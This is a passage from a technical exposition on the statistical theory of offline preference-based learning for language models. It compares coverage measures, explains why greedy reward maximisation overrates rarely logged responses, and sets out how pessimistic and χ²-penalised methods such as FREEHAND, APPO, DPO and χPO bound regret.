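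The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the two mean squares. The mean square of the second factor is the MSE. The mean square of the weight is

E_μ[(π/μ)²] = E_π[π/μ] = C(π),

the coverage coefficient. Therefore

|error in the value of π relative to μ| ≤ √(C(π) × MSE).

Huang and colleagues use a lemma of this form to carry accuracy from logged responses to another policy.

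For one prompt, C(π) is the sum of π(y)²/μ(y) over the responses. With the original logging probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, it is 1 for the logging policy, 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 for always choosing response B and 1/0.01 = 100 for always choosing response C. The earlier calculation with 10,000 comparisons and a million candidate functions gave an MSE of at most 0.095, so the error in response B's value is at most √(2.56 × 0.095) ≈ 0.49. For response C the limit is √(100 × 0.095) ≈ 3.1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first limit rules out only a few values and the second rules out none. Reducing response C's limit to 0.49 would require an MSE 39 times smaller, which would take about 390,000 comparisons.

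The bound is a little wasteful. For the logging policy it allows an error of 0.31, although the value of μ relative to itself is zero and the estimate can't be wrong. The waste disappears if one uses the symmetry between y and y′. Swapping them and averaging the two expressions replaces each weight with half the difference between two weights, and Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

|error| ≤ √((C(π) − 1)/2 × MSE).

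The limit is now 0 for the logging policy, 0.27 for B and 2.2 for C. B's true advantage over the logging policy is 0.5 − 0.205 = 0.295, so if the fitted value is about right, the sharper bound is just enough to show that B is an improvement. It is still too loose to show whether C is one. The MSE alone cannot give a better bound, because the whole error may be in C's reward.

The denominator in C(π) has to be the policy that produced the log, even if training starts from a different model. If the starting model produced A, B and C equally often, a policy that always chooses C would have a coefficient of only 3 relative to that model. But C would still make up 1% of the draws in the log, so the coefficient that governs the error would still be 100.

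### Why preference data need a baseline

For linear rewards, the error in the value of π relative to a baseline is (θ̂ − θ⋆) · (E_π[φ] − v), where E_π[φ] is the average feature vector under π and v is that of the baseline. Zhu and colleagues split this into two factors:

|error| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ × ‖E_π[φ] − v‖_(Σ⁻¹).

The first factor is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the log. The second measures coverage, and it is large when evaluating π depends on feature directions along which the two responses in a logged pair rarely differ. If Σ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues replace it with Σ + λI for a small positive λ.

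To show what happens without a baseline, they give two responses the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so Σ has a 1 in the second diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. The first feature is the same for both responses, so the log contains no information about its weight. With v = 0, the coverage norm of the response (1, 1) is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 10 for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.0001, and grows without limit as λ approaches 0. Setting v = (1, 0) leaves the vector (0, 1), whose norm is at most 1. The data cover the choice between the two responses, but not the absolute reward of either one.

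A poor baseline can make a well-covered policy look uncovered. In the three-response example with separate rewards, consider the policy that always chooses B. Its squared coverage norm is 0.78 if the baseline is the average over the logging policy and 2.1 if the baseline is A. If the baseline is C, it is 51, because the accuracy of every other response's estimated reward then depends on the rare comparisons involving C.

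Researchers therefore recommend baselines that are common in the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most frequent feature vector, while Zhan and colleagues suggest the distribution of one of the two logged responses. Estimating that distribution's average reward from the log adds a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n) to Zhan and colleagues' regret bound. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) suggest the responses that annotators preferred.

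### Comparing the measures of coverage

Many papers use the worst-case density ratio, the largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over all prompts and responses. C(π) averages the same ratio over responses from π, so it can't exceed the worst case. Huang and colleagues define the χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, with a factor of one half, and note that C(π) equals one plus twice this divergence. The factor (C(π) − 1)/2 in the sharper bound is therefore the χ² divergence.

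The average density ratio can be finite even when the largest ratio is infinite. Suppose a policy chooses only how many words to write. After each word, the logging policy stops with probability 2/3 and the evaluated policy stops with probability 1/2. The density ratio for a response of k words is then 1.5ᵏ/2, which is about 1,660 at 20 words and grows without limit. But the evaluated policy writes long responses so rarely that the average, C(π), is only 1.5.

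Neither ratio depends on the reward class. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient that does. For each candidate reward function in the class, they divide the error in the target policy's value relative to the baseline by the root-mean-square error on logged pairs. The coefficient is the largest of these quotients, or zero if none is positive. Because it multiplies a root-mean-square error, its square is the number to compare with C(π).

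With the logging policy as baseline, the coefficient is at most the square root of the worst-case density ratio, and it is zero if the target is the baseline itself. For linear rewards, it is no larger than the feature-covariance norm. A small class of reward functions can make it much smaller than either density ratio implies. If the class contains only the true rewards and a function that swaps the rewards of A and B, the coefficient for always choosing C is about 0.15, because both functions give C the same reward. If the log never contained C, both density ratios would be infinite, but the coefficient would still be finite.

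Zhao and colleagues use another measure, D², that applies to individual responses. For any two functions in the class, we can divide their squared disagreement on a given prompt and response by their mean squared disagreement over responses from the logging policy. D² is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions. Averaging D² over responses from π gives a measure for the policy. D² has the advantage of giving an uncertainty estimate for each response, which an algorithm can subtract from the fitted reward.

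With an unrestricted class, D² is one divided by the joint probability of the prompt and response, so it is more demanding than C(π) when there are many prompts. The logging policy in the example has a C(π) of 1 but an average D² of 3, the number of responses. With 1,000 equally likely prompts of the same kind, the average D² would be 3,000 and C(π) would still be 1. They differ because D² allows a different worst-case pair of functions at every prompt, whereas the fitted reward has a single set of errors spread across all of them. With infinitely many prompts and an unrestricted class, D² can be infinite even though the density ratio is 1 everywhere.

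When responses share features, logged data can cover a response that the logging policy rarely produces. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the last of which is rare in the data. With numerical rewards, accurate estimates for the first two responses determine both weights, and therefore the reward of (1, 1). If the logging policy produces (1, 1) 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two, the D² of (1, 1) is 3.9, while the density ratio for a policy that always chooses it is 100.

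Preference labels remove this advantage. Comparing (1, 0) with (0, 1) reveals only the difference between the two weights, so weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) predict the same labels. The response (1, 1) is the best of the three under the first weights and the worst under the second. For comparisons, Zhao and colleagues define a version of D² that removes an offset for each prompt. Their printed formula lets the offset vary with the response, which would make D² zero everywhere for rewards between 0 and 1, but their proof needs the same offset for all responses to a prompt. Using the logging policy's average as that offset gives the response (1, 1) a D² of 99. A coverage result for numerical rewards may therefore fail for preferences, even with the same policy, features and prompts.

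The table gives each measure for four policies in the original three-response example. It lists the square of the feature-covariance norm, with the logging policy's average as the baseline, and the version of D² for numerical rewards.

| Measure | Logging policy | Always B | B 90%, C 10% | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case density ratio | 1 | 2.6 | 10 | 100 |
| Average density ratio, C(π) | 1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 100 |
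| D², unrestricted class | 3 | 2.6 | 12.3 | 100 |
| Squared norm, separate rewards | 0 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 49.5 |
| Squared norm, one shared feature | 0 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 4.8 |

The policy that chooses C 10% of the time has a C(π) of 3.1, so occasional use of a rare response adds little to C(π), although the worst-case ratio rises to 10. With the shared feature, the error in the value of always choosing C is at most √(4.8 × 0.095) ≈ 0.68, compared with 2.2 when C has a separate reward. If the log never contained C and split 60 to 40 between A and B, both density ratios would be infinite, but the squared norm with the shared feature would be only 5.3.

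### Covering one policy or every policy

Regret compares two policies, so it involves two value errors. Let π⋆ be the comparison policy and π̂ the policy with the highest fitted value, which is what a greedy method chooses. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π⋆), the regret can't exceed the sum of the two errors:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C(π⋆) × MSE) + √(C(π̂) × MSE).

The first term depends on a fixed policy, but the second depends on the learned policy, which varies with the log and may favour the rare responses whose rewards the fitted model overestimates. A guarantee given in advance must therefore allow for the largest C(π) among all the policies the learner might output. All-policy coverage requires this largest value to be small. Single-policy coverage requires only that C(π⋆) be small, and pessimistic methods can achieve guarantees that depend only on C(π⋆).

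The coefficients for the two conditions can differ greatly. If the example also had a useless response D that the logging policy produced once in 10,000 draws, the coefficient for always choosing B would hardly change, but the all-policy coefficient would rise from 100 to 10,000 and the greedy guarantee would become ten times weaker. In Huang and colleagues' example with P, Q, R and S, always choosing P has a coefficient of 2 and always choosing Q has a coefficient of 2n, so all-policy coverage worsens in proportion to the size of the log.

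Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable even for a single policy. Zhan and colleagues prove that for any C > 1 there is a logging distribution for which every method has an expected regret of at least order

min{C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)}

on some problem where the worst-case density ratio of the best policy is at most C. With C = 100 and n = 10,000, the square root is about 0.1. Their upper bound for a pessimistic method nearly matches this in its dependence on C and n, so a cleverer algorithm can't remove the cost of a rarely logged best response without further assumptions about the reward.

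All-policy coverage is much harder to obtain with language models. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the smallest worst-case density ratio that a single logging distribution can achieve across all policies in a class. If the class contains every possible policy, the best choice is to log all responses to each prompt equally often, and the ratio equals the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. The ratio can be far smaller if the learner chooses among a few policies, because an equal mixture of K policies covers each of them with a density ratio of at most K.

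## Why can choosing the highest-scoring response fail, and what does pessimism change?

A greedy method fits a reward model and then picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Even if each fitted reward is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one is likely to be too high, because a large positive error helps a response rank first. Errors are largest for responses with few comparisons, so a greedy method tends to pick rarely logged responses that did well by chance in those comparisons. This becomes more likely as the number of rarely logged responses grows.

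### The effect of a hundred rare, useless responses

We now add 100 useless responses to the example with A, B and C. Each has a true reward of 0 and a logging probability of 0.0001, so A's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.59 to make room. We set A's reward to zero and let the fit give every other response a reward between −3 and 3.

In a log of 1,000 comparisons, each useless response appears in 0.2 comparisons on average. About 82 of them never appear, and most of the other 18 appear once. A useless response wins a comparison with probability about 0.45, since its most common opponent, A, is no better. On average, about eight useless responses win every comparison they appear in, and maximum likelihood gives these the top reward of 3. C's reward is fitted from about 20 comparisons and usually lies between 0 and 2. The greedy method therefore picks a useless response in more than 99.9% of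 logs, with a regret of 1.

Even with a hundred times as much data, or 100,000 comparisons, each useless response appears about 20 times and its fitted reward has a standard error of about 0.45. The largest of 100 such errors is typically above 1, so in most logs a useless response still scores higher than C.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split regret into parts that show where the trouble comes from. For single responses, with Ĵ the value under the fitted reward, their decomposition is

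Regret = [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] + [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)].

The first bracket is the overestimate of the learned policy, called spurious correlation. The second is the underestimate of the best policy, called intrinsic uncertainty. The third is never positive for a greedy method. If C's fitted reward is 0.9 and a useless response has a fitted reward of 3, the brackets are 3, 0.1 and −2.1, which add up to the regret of 1.

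The first bracket is the reason that a greedy guarantee needs all-policy coverage, since the learner selects π̂ using the same errors.

### A problem where more data does not help

Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.9 that choosing the highest-scoring response can fail at every sample size, even when the log covers the best response well. Their example has one prompt and four responses, with rewards linear in the features.

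| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The true weights are −1 and 0.1. The log contains n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂, which determine the second weight accurately when n is large. It contains only one comparison of a₂ with a₃, which is the only evidence about the first weight.

Although a₂ is worse than a₃, it wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. If it wins and the log is long, the fitted first weight is almost certainly positive, which puts a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃. The greedy method then picks a₁ or a₂ and has a regret of at least 1. Its expected regret therefore stays at about 0.27 however large n becomes. The published proof gets the theorem's figure of 0.1 from a cruder count, and its concentration step applies to n above 500. On the same log, the pessimistic method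 has a regret of at most C log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant.

The proof changes the mix of comparisons as n grows, although the theorem's wording suggests a single sampling distribution. The pair a₂ and a₃ makes up 1/n of the log, so the log contains only one comparison of them, however long it is. If the pair made up a fixed 1%, a log of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 100 comparisons of the pair, and a₂ would win at least half of those in only about one log in a million.

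The theorem therefore shows that no useful guarantee for greedy methods can depend only on n and on coverage of the best policy, because the log covers a₄ well at every n. It does not show that a greedy method keeps failing as n grows under one fixed logging policy. Language-model logs may be closer to this construction than a log with a fixed 1% share would be, since a model can produce so many different responses that a longer log keeps adding ones that appear only once. The result applies to regret without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Greedy methods can suffice when the objective includes that penalty.

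The problem also shows that regret can be large even when the error on logged data is small. If n = 10,000 and the weight vector has length at most 2, as in the proof, one unlucky label moves the first weight from −1 to about 1.4. This error affects one comparison in 10,000, so the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the log is only about 0.03, but the regret is 1. A held-out sample from the same source would hardly reveal the mistake, because it too would contain almost no comparisons of a₂ with a₃.

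### Pessimism with linear rewards

Pessimism replaces a policy's fitted value with the lowest value consistent with the data. Cautious methods had already worked in practice in offline reinforcement learning when Jin and colleagues supplied a general theory. Their method subtracts the uncertainty bonus that online learners often add to encourage exploration.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied pessimism to a single choice among actions with numerical rewards. Choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound gives a regret of order √(C⋆/n), up to logarithmic factors, where C⋆ is the density ratio of the best action alone. Zhu and colleagues then extended pessimism to preferences, using an algorithm with three steps.

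First, the learner fits the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood and forms a confidence set, which contains every weight vector θ that satisfies

‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ + λI) ≤ b.

The radius b is the error bound in Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

Second, the learner finds each policy's lowest value relative to a baseline feature vector v, over all weights in the set. Minimising a linear function over an ellipsoid gives

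V(π) = θ̂ · (E_π[φ] − v) − b ‖E_π[φ] − v‖_((Σ + λI)⁻¹).

This is the fitted value minus the product of the radius and the policy's coverage norm. Third, the learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest V.

In the four-response problem with a₃ as the baseline, the coverage norm is about 1 for a₄ and about √n for a₁. Since b shrinks like 1/√n, the deduction for a₄ shrinks too, while the deduction for a₁ stays roughly constant. The confidence set includes the true weights, so the worst-case value of a₁ can't exceed its true value of −0.9. The pessimistic method therefore chooses a₃ at first and switches to a₄ once the deduction for a₄ drops below 0.1.

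The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. Write J_v(π) for the true value of π relative to the baseline. Then

Regret = [J_v(π⋆) − V(π⋆)] + [V(π⋆) − V(π̂)] + [V(π̂) − J_v(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises V. The third is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, because V is a minimum over that set. Only the first bracket remains. It consists of the error in the fitted value of π⋆ plus the deduction for π⋆, and each is at most b times the coverage norm. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

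Regret ≤ 2b ‖E_π⋆[φ] − v‖_((Σ + λI)⁻¹).

This is Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues. The bound contains no coverage term for π̂ because pessimism keeps the learner from choosing a policy just because its value was overestimated. The same proof works with any other policy in place of π⋆, so the bound compares the learned policy with every policy at once and is tightest for those the log covers best.

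Their Theorem 3.10 gives a matching lower bound. Let Λ ≥ 2 be an upper limit on the coverage norm of the best policy, with a baseline of zero. For d > 6 and n at least of order dΛ², every method has a regret of at least order

Λ √(d/n)

on some problem that respects this limit. The proof uses d/3 prompts, each with a common response, a rare response and a reference response of fixed reward. At each prompt, the rare response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the common one. Only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the rare response, so its reward has a standard error of order Λ√(d/n). A gap of that size is too small to detect reliably, and any learner will guess wrongly at a constant share of the prompts.

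Pessimism therefore has the best possible dependence on d, n and coverage. The two bounds differ in the factor 1/γ, which enters through b and grows exponentially with the range of rewards. That range is fixed in the lower-bound problems.

### Pessimism with general reward classes

A neural reward model has no weight ellipsoid of this kind, so Zhan and colleagues define the confidence set directly from the likelihood. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the maximum-likelihood fit r̂ and keeps every reward function in the class whose total log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum. For each policy, it computes the policy's value minus the value of a baseline distribution under each of these functions, and uses the smallest difference as the policy's score. It then picks the policy with the highest score.

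In the example with 100 useless responses, one that won its only comparison, against A, has a fitted reward of 3. If ζ = 2, its worst-case value is −1.9, because lowering its reward that far reduces the log-likelihood by only 2. Lowering B's reward to A's level would reduce the log-likelihood by about 14, because hundreds of comparisons are evidence against the two rewards being equal. The likelihood set thus distinguishes a well-supported reward from one that is high by luck, without a formula for the standard error.

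For the guarantee, Zhan and colleagues set ζ to a constant times log(N_b(1/n)/δ), where N_b is the bracketing number. With probability at least 1 − δ, two things are then true. The set contains the true reward, and every function in it has a mean squared error on logged pairs of at most order κ² log(N_b(1/n)/δ)/n. The same three brackets then reduce the regret to the error for the target policy, and the coverage coefficient C_r, defined for the reward class, converts the error on the log into an error in that policy's value. The result is their Theorem 1:

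Regret ≤ √(c C_r² κ² log(N_b(1/n)/δ) / n), where c is a constant.

C_r is zero when the target policy is the baseline, so the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking the baseline from the log therefore guards against doing worse than the data source, apart from the error in estimating the baseline's average reward.

### What caution costs

For the original three responses, with A as the baseline, we deduct two standard errors from each fitted reward. The table shows the outcome when the fitted rewards happen to be exactly right.

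| Comparisons | Score for B | Score for C | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 − 0.19 = 0.31 | 1.00 − 0.97 = 0.03 | B | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 | 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90 | C | 0 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the pessimistic learner rejects the best response, C, even though its reward estimate is perfect. The learner switches to C at about 2,400 comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of standard errors deducted, so deducting five standard errors would delay the switch until about 15,000 comparisons.

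Fitted rewards vary from log to log, so the table understates how often each method picks C. With 1,000 comparisons, the greedy method does better in this example. It picks C in about 85% of logs and has an average regret of about 0.08, while the pessimistic method picks C in only about 28% and has an average regret of 0.36. Adding the 100 useless responses raises the greedy method's regret to about 1 but leaves the pessimistic method's at about 0.36. Whether pessimism reduces regret therefore depends on how many poorly estimated responses could get the top score.

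One reply to this objection is that pessimism's guarantee is relative to policies that the log covers, so it does not extend to finding C. By the proof above, the regret relative to always choosing B is at most twice B's deduction, or 0.38, provided that the true rewards lie within two standard errors of the fitted ones. The corresponding limit for C is 1.9, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues describe the learned policy as a "best effort" for the given data set, since their lower bound rules out a better guarantee up to certain factors. This reply is strong for a learner who must guard against the hardest problem, but weaker for one who has good reason to think that rare responses are often good, because a lower bound for the hardest problem does not make pessimism the best choice on a typical one.

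Even in the worst case, a deduction for uncertainty is not always the best way to be cautious. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half of the log, the error from choosing the most frequent action shrinks exponentially as the log grows, and the lower-confidence-bound method does not match that rate. But a learner would have to know in advance that the best action was this common in the log. They also prove that in a problem with a single context, the lower-confidence-bound method can't be optimal for every degree of coverage.

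It also matters how the learner calculates the worst case. It can subtract a penalty from each response's score separately, or find the single reward function that makes the whole policy look worst. Separate penalties can combine errors that no single function would make together. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) warn that too much pessimism can hide good policies, so they take the minimum over whole functions. In linear problems with few actions, this reduces the required sample size by a factor of order d compared with an earlier method that used separate penalties. Both preference algorithms described above also take the minimum over whole functions.

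### Making pessimism computable

FREEHAND's last step is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. For each candidate policy, the learner must find the reward function that gives it the lowest value among all those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. With a neural network, this set of functions has no simple shape, and the worst function can change whenever the policy does. Zhan and colleagues' theorem covers this constrained version, but they suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on poor likelihood. The learner would then alternate between gradient steps that change the reward to lower the policy's value and steps that change the policy to raise it.

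Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a likelihood penalty without the right multiplier does not guarantee statistical efficiency. Their algorithm, APPO, uses a different penalty. For single responses with logging policy μ, it scores a policy by

V(π) = min over r of { J_r(π) − J_r(μ) + w D(r, r̂) },

where J_r is the value under reward r. D(r, r̂) is the average absolute difference between the reward gaps that r and r̂ assign to a pair of responses from μ.

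A short argument shows why this works. Let K be the worst-case density ratio of π⋆, and choose w ≥ K. Changing the reward from r̂ to r can lower the relative value of π⋆ by at most K D(r, r̂), and the penalty adds at least that much back. So V(π⋆) is no lower than the fitted relative value of π⋆. For the learned policy, the minimum is no higher than the result of inserting the true reward, so V(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) − J(μ) + w D(r⋆, r̂). Since V(π̂) ≥ V(π⋆), combining these gives

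Regret ≤ (K + w) D(r⋆, r̂).

The last factor is an error on logged pairs, which maximum likelihood already controls. The argument needs no confidence set, but it requires w to be at least K, and the learner usually does not know K.

APPO's need for labelled comparisons also grows faster with the density ratio than FREEHAND's, although Kang and Oh describe the two as matching. APPO's requirement grows in proportion to K², whereas FREEHAND's grows at most in proportion to K. When K is 100, that is a further factor of 100.

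Both papers also treat tasks with many successive decisions, where the learner must estimate how actions change the situation. For these tasks, APPO represents the reward through a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each situation and action. Its theorem therefore assumes that its function class contains the value function of every policy under every candidate reward. To reach a regret of ε, the theorem requires a number of unlabelled trajectories that grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for FREEHAND. Halving the regret therefore takes 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories with APPO, compared with four times as many with FREEHAND.

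*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) avoids the value function. Its algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning, searches for the worst combination of a reward function and a model of how situations change, and separately penalizes moving each away from its maximum-likelihood fit. The required sample size grows like 1/ε², but the bound includes an extra factor, M_P, which measures how far the policies visited during training differ from the logged data. A large M_P makes the bound weak even if the log covers the best policy well, so part of the requirement to cover all policies returns. Single responses involve no changes of situation, so the term for modeling them disappears and the objective has the same form as APPO's.

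Both algorithms are practical in that gradient methods can run them. But with neural networks, the inner minimisation is generally not convex, so training isn't guaranteed to find the true worst case.

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated control problems, using 500 or 1,000 comparisons labelled from the true reward. APPO's average rank among five methods was 2.1, against 2.3 for Implicit Q-Learning, a standard offline algorithm, run on an ordinary fitted reward. Results varied greatly by task. With 1,000 comparisons, APPO succeeded at turning a dial 81% of the time, against 69% for the standard method. On a sweeping task, it succeeded only 17% of the time, against 88%.

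In tests by Wang and Zhou on the same tasks, Model-based Conservative Planning had a higher average success rate than APPO in 11 of 16 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. It beat the standard method in nine. These tests mostly compare pessimistic methods with each other, since Zhu and colleagues list Implicit Q-Learning among the practical approximations to pessimism. Wang and Zhou tested the effect of pessimism more directly by removing parts of their algorithm. On a lever-pulling task with 1,000 comparisons, the algorithm made little progress when they removed either the penalty on the reward or the penalty on the model of the situation.

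## Is it enough to keep the new policy close to the logging policy?

Developers of language models usually maximise the fitted reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and rarely search for the worst reward function that fits the data. They hope that a policy near the data will stay where the reward model is accurate. We can test this by measuring regret in reward, without the penalty. We first assume that the reference policy is the logging policy μ.

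### The KL penalty and its closed form

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖μ) = E_π[log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x))], which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With Ĵ for the value under the fitted reward r̂, the learner maximises

Ĵ(π) − β KL(π‖μ).

The solution has a closed form:

π_β(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r̂ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes E[β log Z(x)] − β KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π_β.

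Suppose the fitted rewards equal the true ones in the example with responses A, B and C. The probability of C, the best response, then rises from 1% to 2% with β = 1 and to 79% with β = 0.1.

### Direct preference optimisation

For a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Standard RLHF instead samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither the sampling nor a separate reward model. It starts from the closed form solved for the reward:

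r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, called its implicit reward. In a comparison, Z(x) cancels, so the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the policy:

L(π) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(β log[π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)/μ(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)] − β log[π(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)/μ(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)]).

If a policy doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, its implicit reward difference at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14. Huang and colleagues note that when the policy class consists of the closed-form solutions for a class of rewards, DPO returns the same policy as fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and then applying the KL penalty. DPO therefore relies on the fitted reward just as much, and only the KL penalty limits that reliance.

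### Why the KL penalty is a weak guard

If fitted rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z(x) is at least 1, so the closed form guarantees only that π/μ is at most exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response can become about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the logging policy.

The KL penalty for moving away from the logging policy grows too slowly to offset the possible error in the new policy's value. Suppose the new policy always gives one response, which the logging policy gives with probability p. The penalty is then β log(1/p), while the possible error grows like √(1/p). Making the response 100 times rarer under the logging policy adds only 0.46 to the penalty at β = 0.1 but multiplies the possible error by ten.

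The χ² divergence grows much faster. It equals (C(π) − 1)/2, or about 1/(2p) for this policy when p is small. If we replace the KL penalty with β χ²(π‖μ), the best policy satisfies

π(y | x)/μ(y | x) = max{0, 1 + (r̂(x, y) − λ(x))/β},

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. λ(x) can't be below the lowest reward, since every ratio would then exceed 1. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + R/β, which is 11 for the same R and β.

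The example of the 100 useless responses that caused the greedy method to choose badly shows the difference. Suppose the fitted rewards are right for A, B and C, but are 3 for eight of the useless responses and 0 for the other 92.

| Penalty | Share of B | Share of C | Share of the eight overrated responses | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| KL, β = 0.6 | 54% | 3% | 7% | 0.30 |
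| χ², β = 0.1 | 90% | 7% | 2% | 0.53 |

With the KL penalty, the value is at most about 0.30 for any β, because a β large enough to suppress the overrated responses also keeps the policy close to the logging policy, under which A is common. With the χ² penalty, the value reaches 0.71 at β = 0.007.

The two penalties nearly agree for small changes. Raising C's probability from 1% to 2% in the original example gives a KL divergence of 0.004 and a χ² divergence of 0.005, whereas always choosing C gives 4.6 and 49.5. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which adds numerical ratings to DPO, similarly concludes that KL is strictly worse than χ² in the worst case, but that the gap stays small if the policy class rules out large departures from the reference policy.

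### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues turn the χ² penalty into a training loss, as DPO does with the KL penalty. For a penalty of the form β E_μ[f(π/μ)], with f convex and differentiable, the reward of any response that the best policy still produces equals β f′(π/μ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Up to a constant, f′ is the logarithm of the ratio π/μ for KL and the ratio itself for χ².

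The χ² penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, however, and the equation then fails for that response. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. The two derivatives add up to

φ(z) = z + log z.

χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) is DPO with φ(π/μ) in place of log(π/μ), a one-line code change. It also clips the implicit reward difference to the range from −2R to 2R. To raise a response's implicit reward by 1 at β = 0.1, DPO must raise its probability ratio from 1 to 22,000, while χPO must raise it only to about 9. The weight on the KL part can be very small, since any positive weight up to that of the χ² part gives the same guarantee.

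### How the penalty cancels the error

Write D(π) for χ²(π‖μ). With MSE again the mean squared error on logged pairs, the coverage inequality derived earlier becomes

|error in the value of π relative to μ| ≤ √(D(π) × MSE).

The χ² divergence is thus the factor by which squared reward errors can grow when the learner moves from μ to π. The learned policy π̂ maximises Ĵ(π) − βD(π), so Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most βD(π⋆) − βD(π̂). Adding the value errors of both policies gives

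Regret ≤ √(D(π⋆) MSE) + βD(π⋆) + [√(D(π̂) MSE) − βD(π̂)].

The bracket is at most MSE/(4β) for any π̂, because a linear term grows faster than a square root. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the learned policy's coverage. The same step fails with a KL penalty, since D(π̂) can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

This argument covers the pure χ² penalty. Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues has the same structure for χPO. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the regret relative to every policy π⋆ is at most

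V e^(2R) √(C(π⋆) log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β C(π⋆) + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V bounds the differences in implicit reward. The first term is the error in estimating the value of π⋆. The second is bias from the penalty, which counts against π⋆ even when the fitted reward is perfect. The third is the remaining error from overrating the learned policy, and it grows as β shrinks.

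The theorem assumes that the log comes from the reference policy and that the class contains the best penalised policy under the true reward. It also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, because Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for arbitrary preferences. The theorem measures coverage with C(π⋆), which ignores features that responses share. Huang and colleagues think their techniques cannot handle a tighter measure.

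### Choosing β

The β that minimizes the simplified bound is √(MSE/(4D(π⋆))), so it depends on π⋆, the policy the learner hopes to match. With a million comparisons, the earlier calculation limits the MSE to about 0.00095. The best β is then 0.017 for matching B, which limits regret relative to B to 0.054, and 0.0022 for matching C, which limits regret relative to C to 0.43. Using the β chosen for C raises the limit relative to B to 0.14, while using the β chosen for B raises the limit relative to C to 1.09, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

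A learner who does not know C(π⋆) can set β in proportion to 1/√n. The bound then scales as C(π⋆)/√n instead of √(C(π⋆)/n). Huang and colleagues call this rate slightly worse, but it makes the required number of comparisons grow with the square of C(π⋆). For the policy that always chooses C, this multiplies the requirement by another 100. They also prove that some β achieves the better rate against every comparison policy at once when a class of rewards defines the policy class. But this β depends on the policies' unknown true values, and they know of no way to choose it from data.

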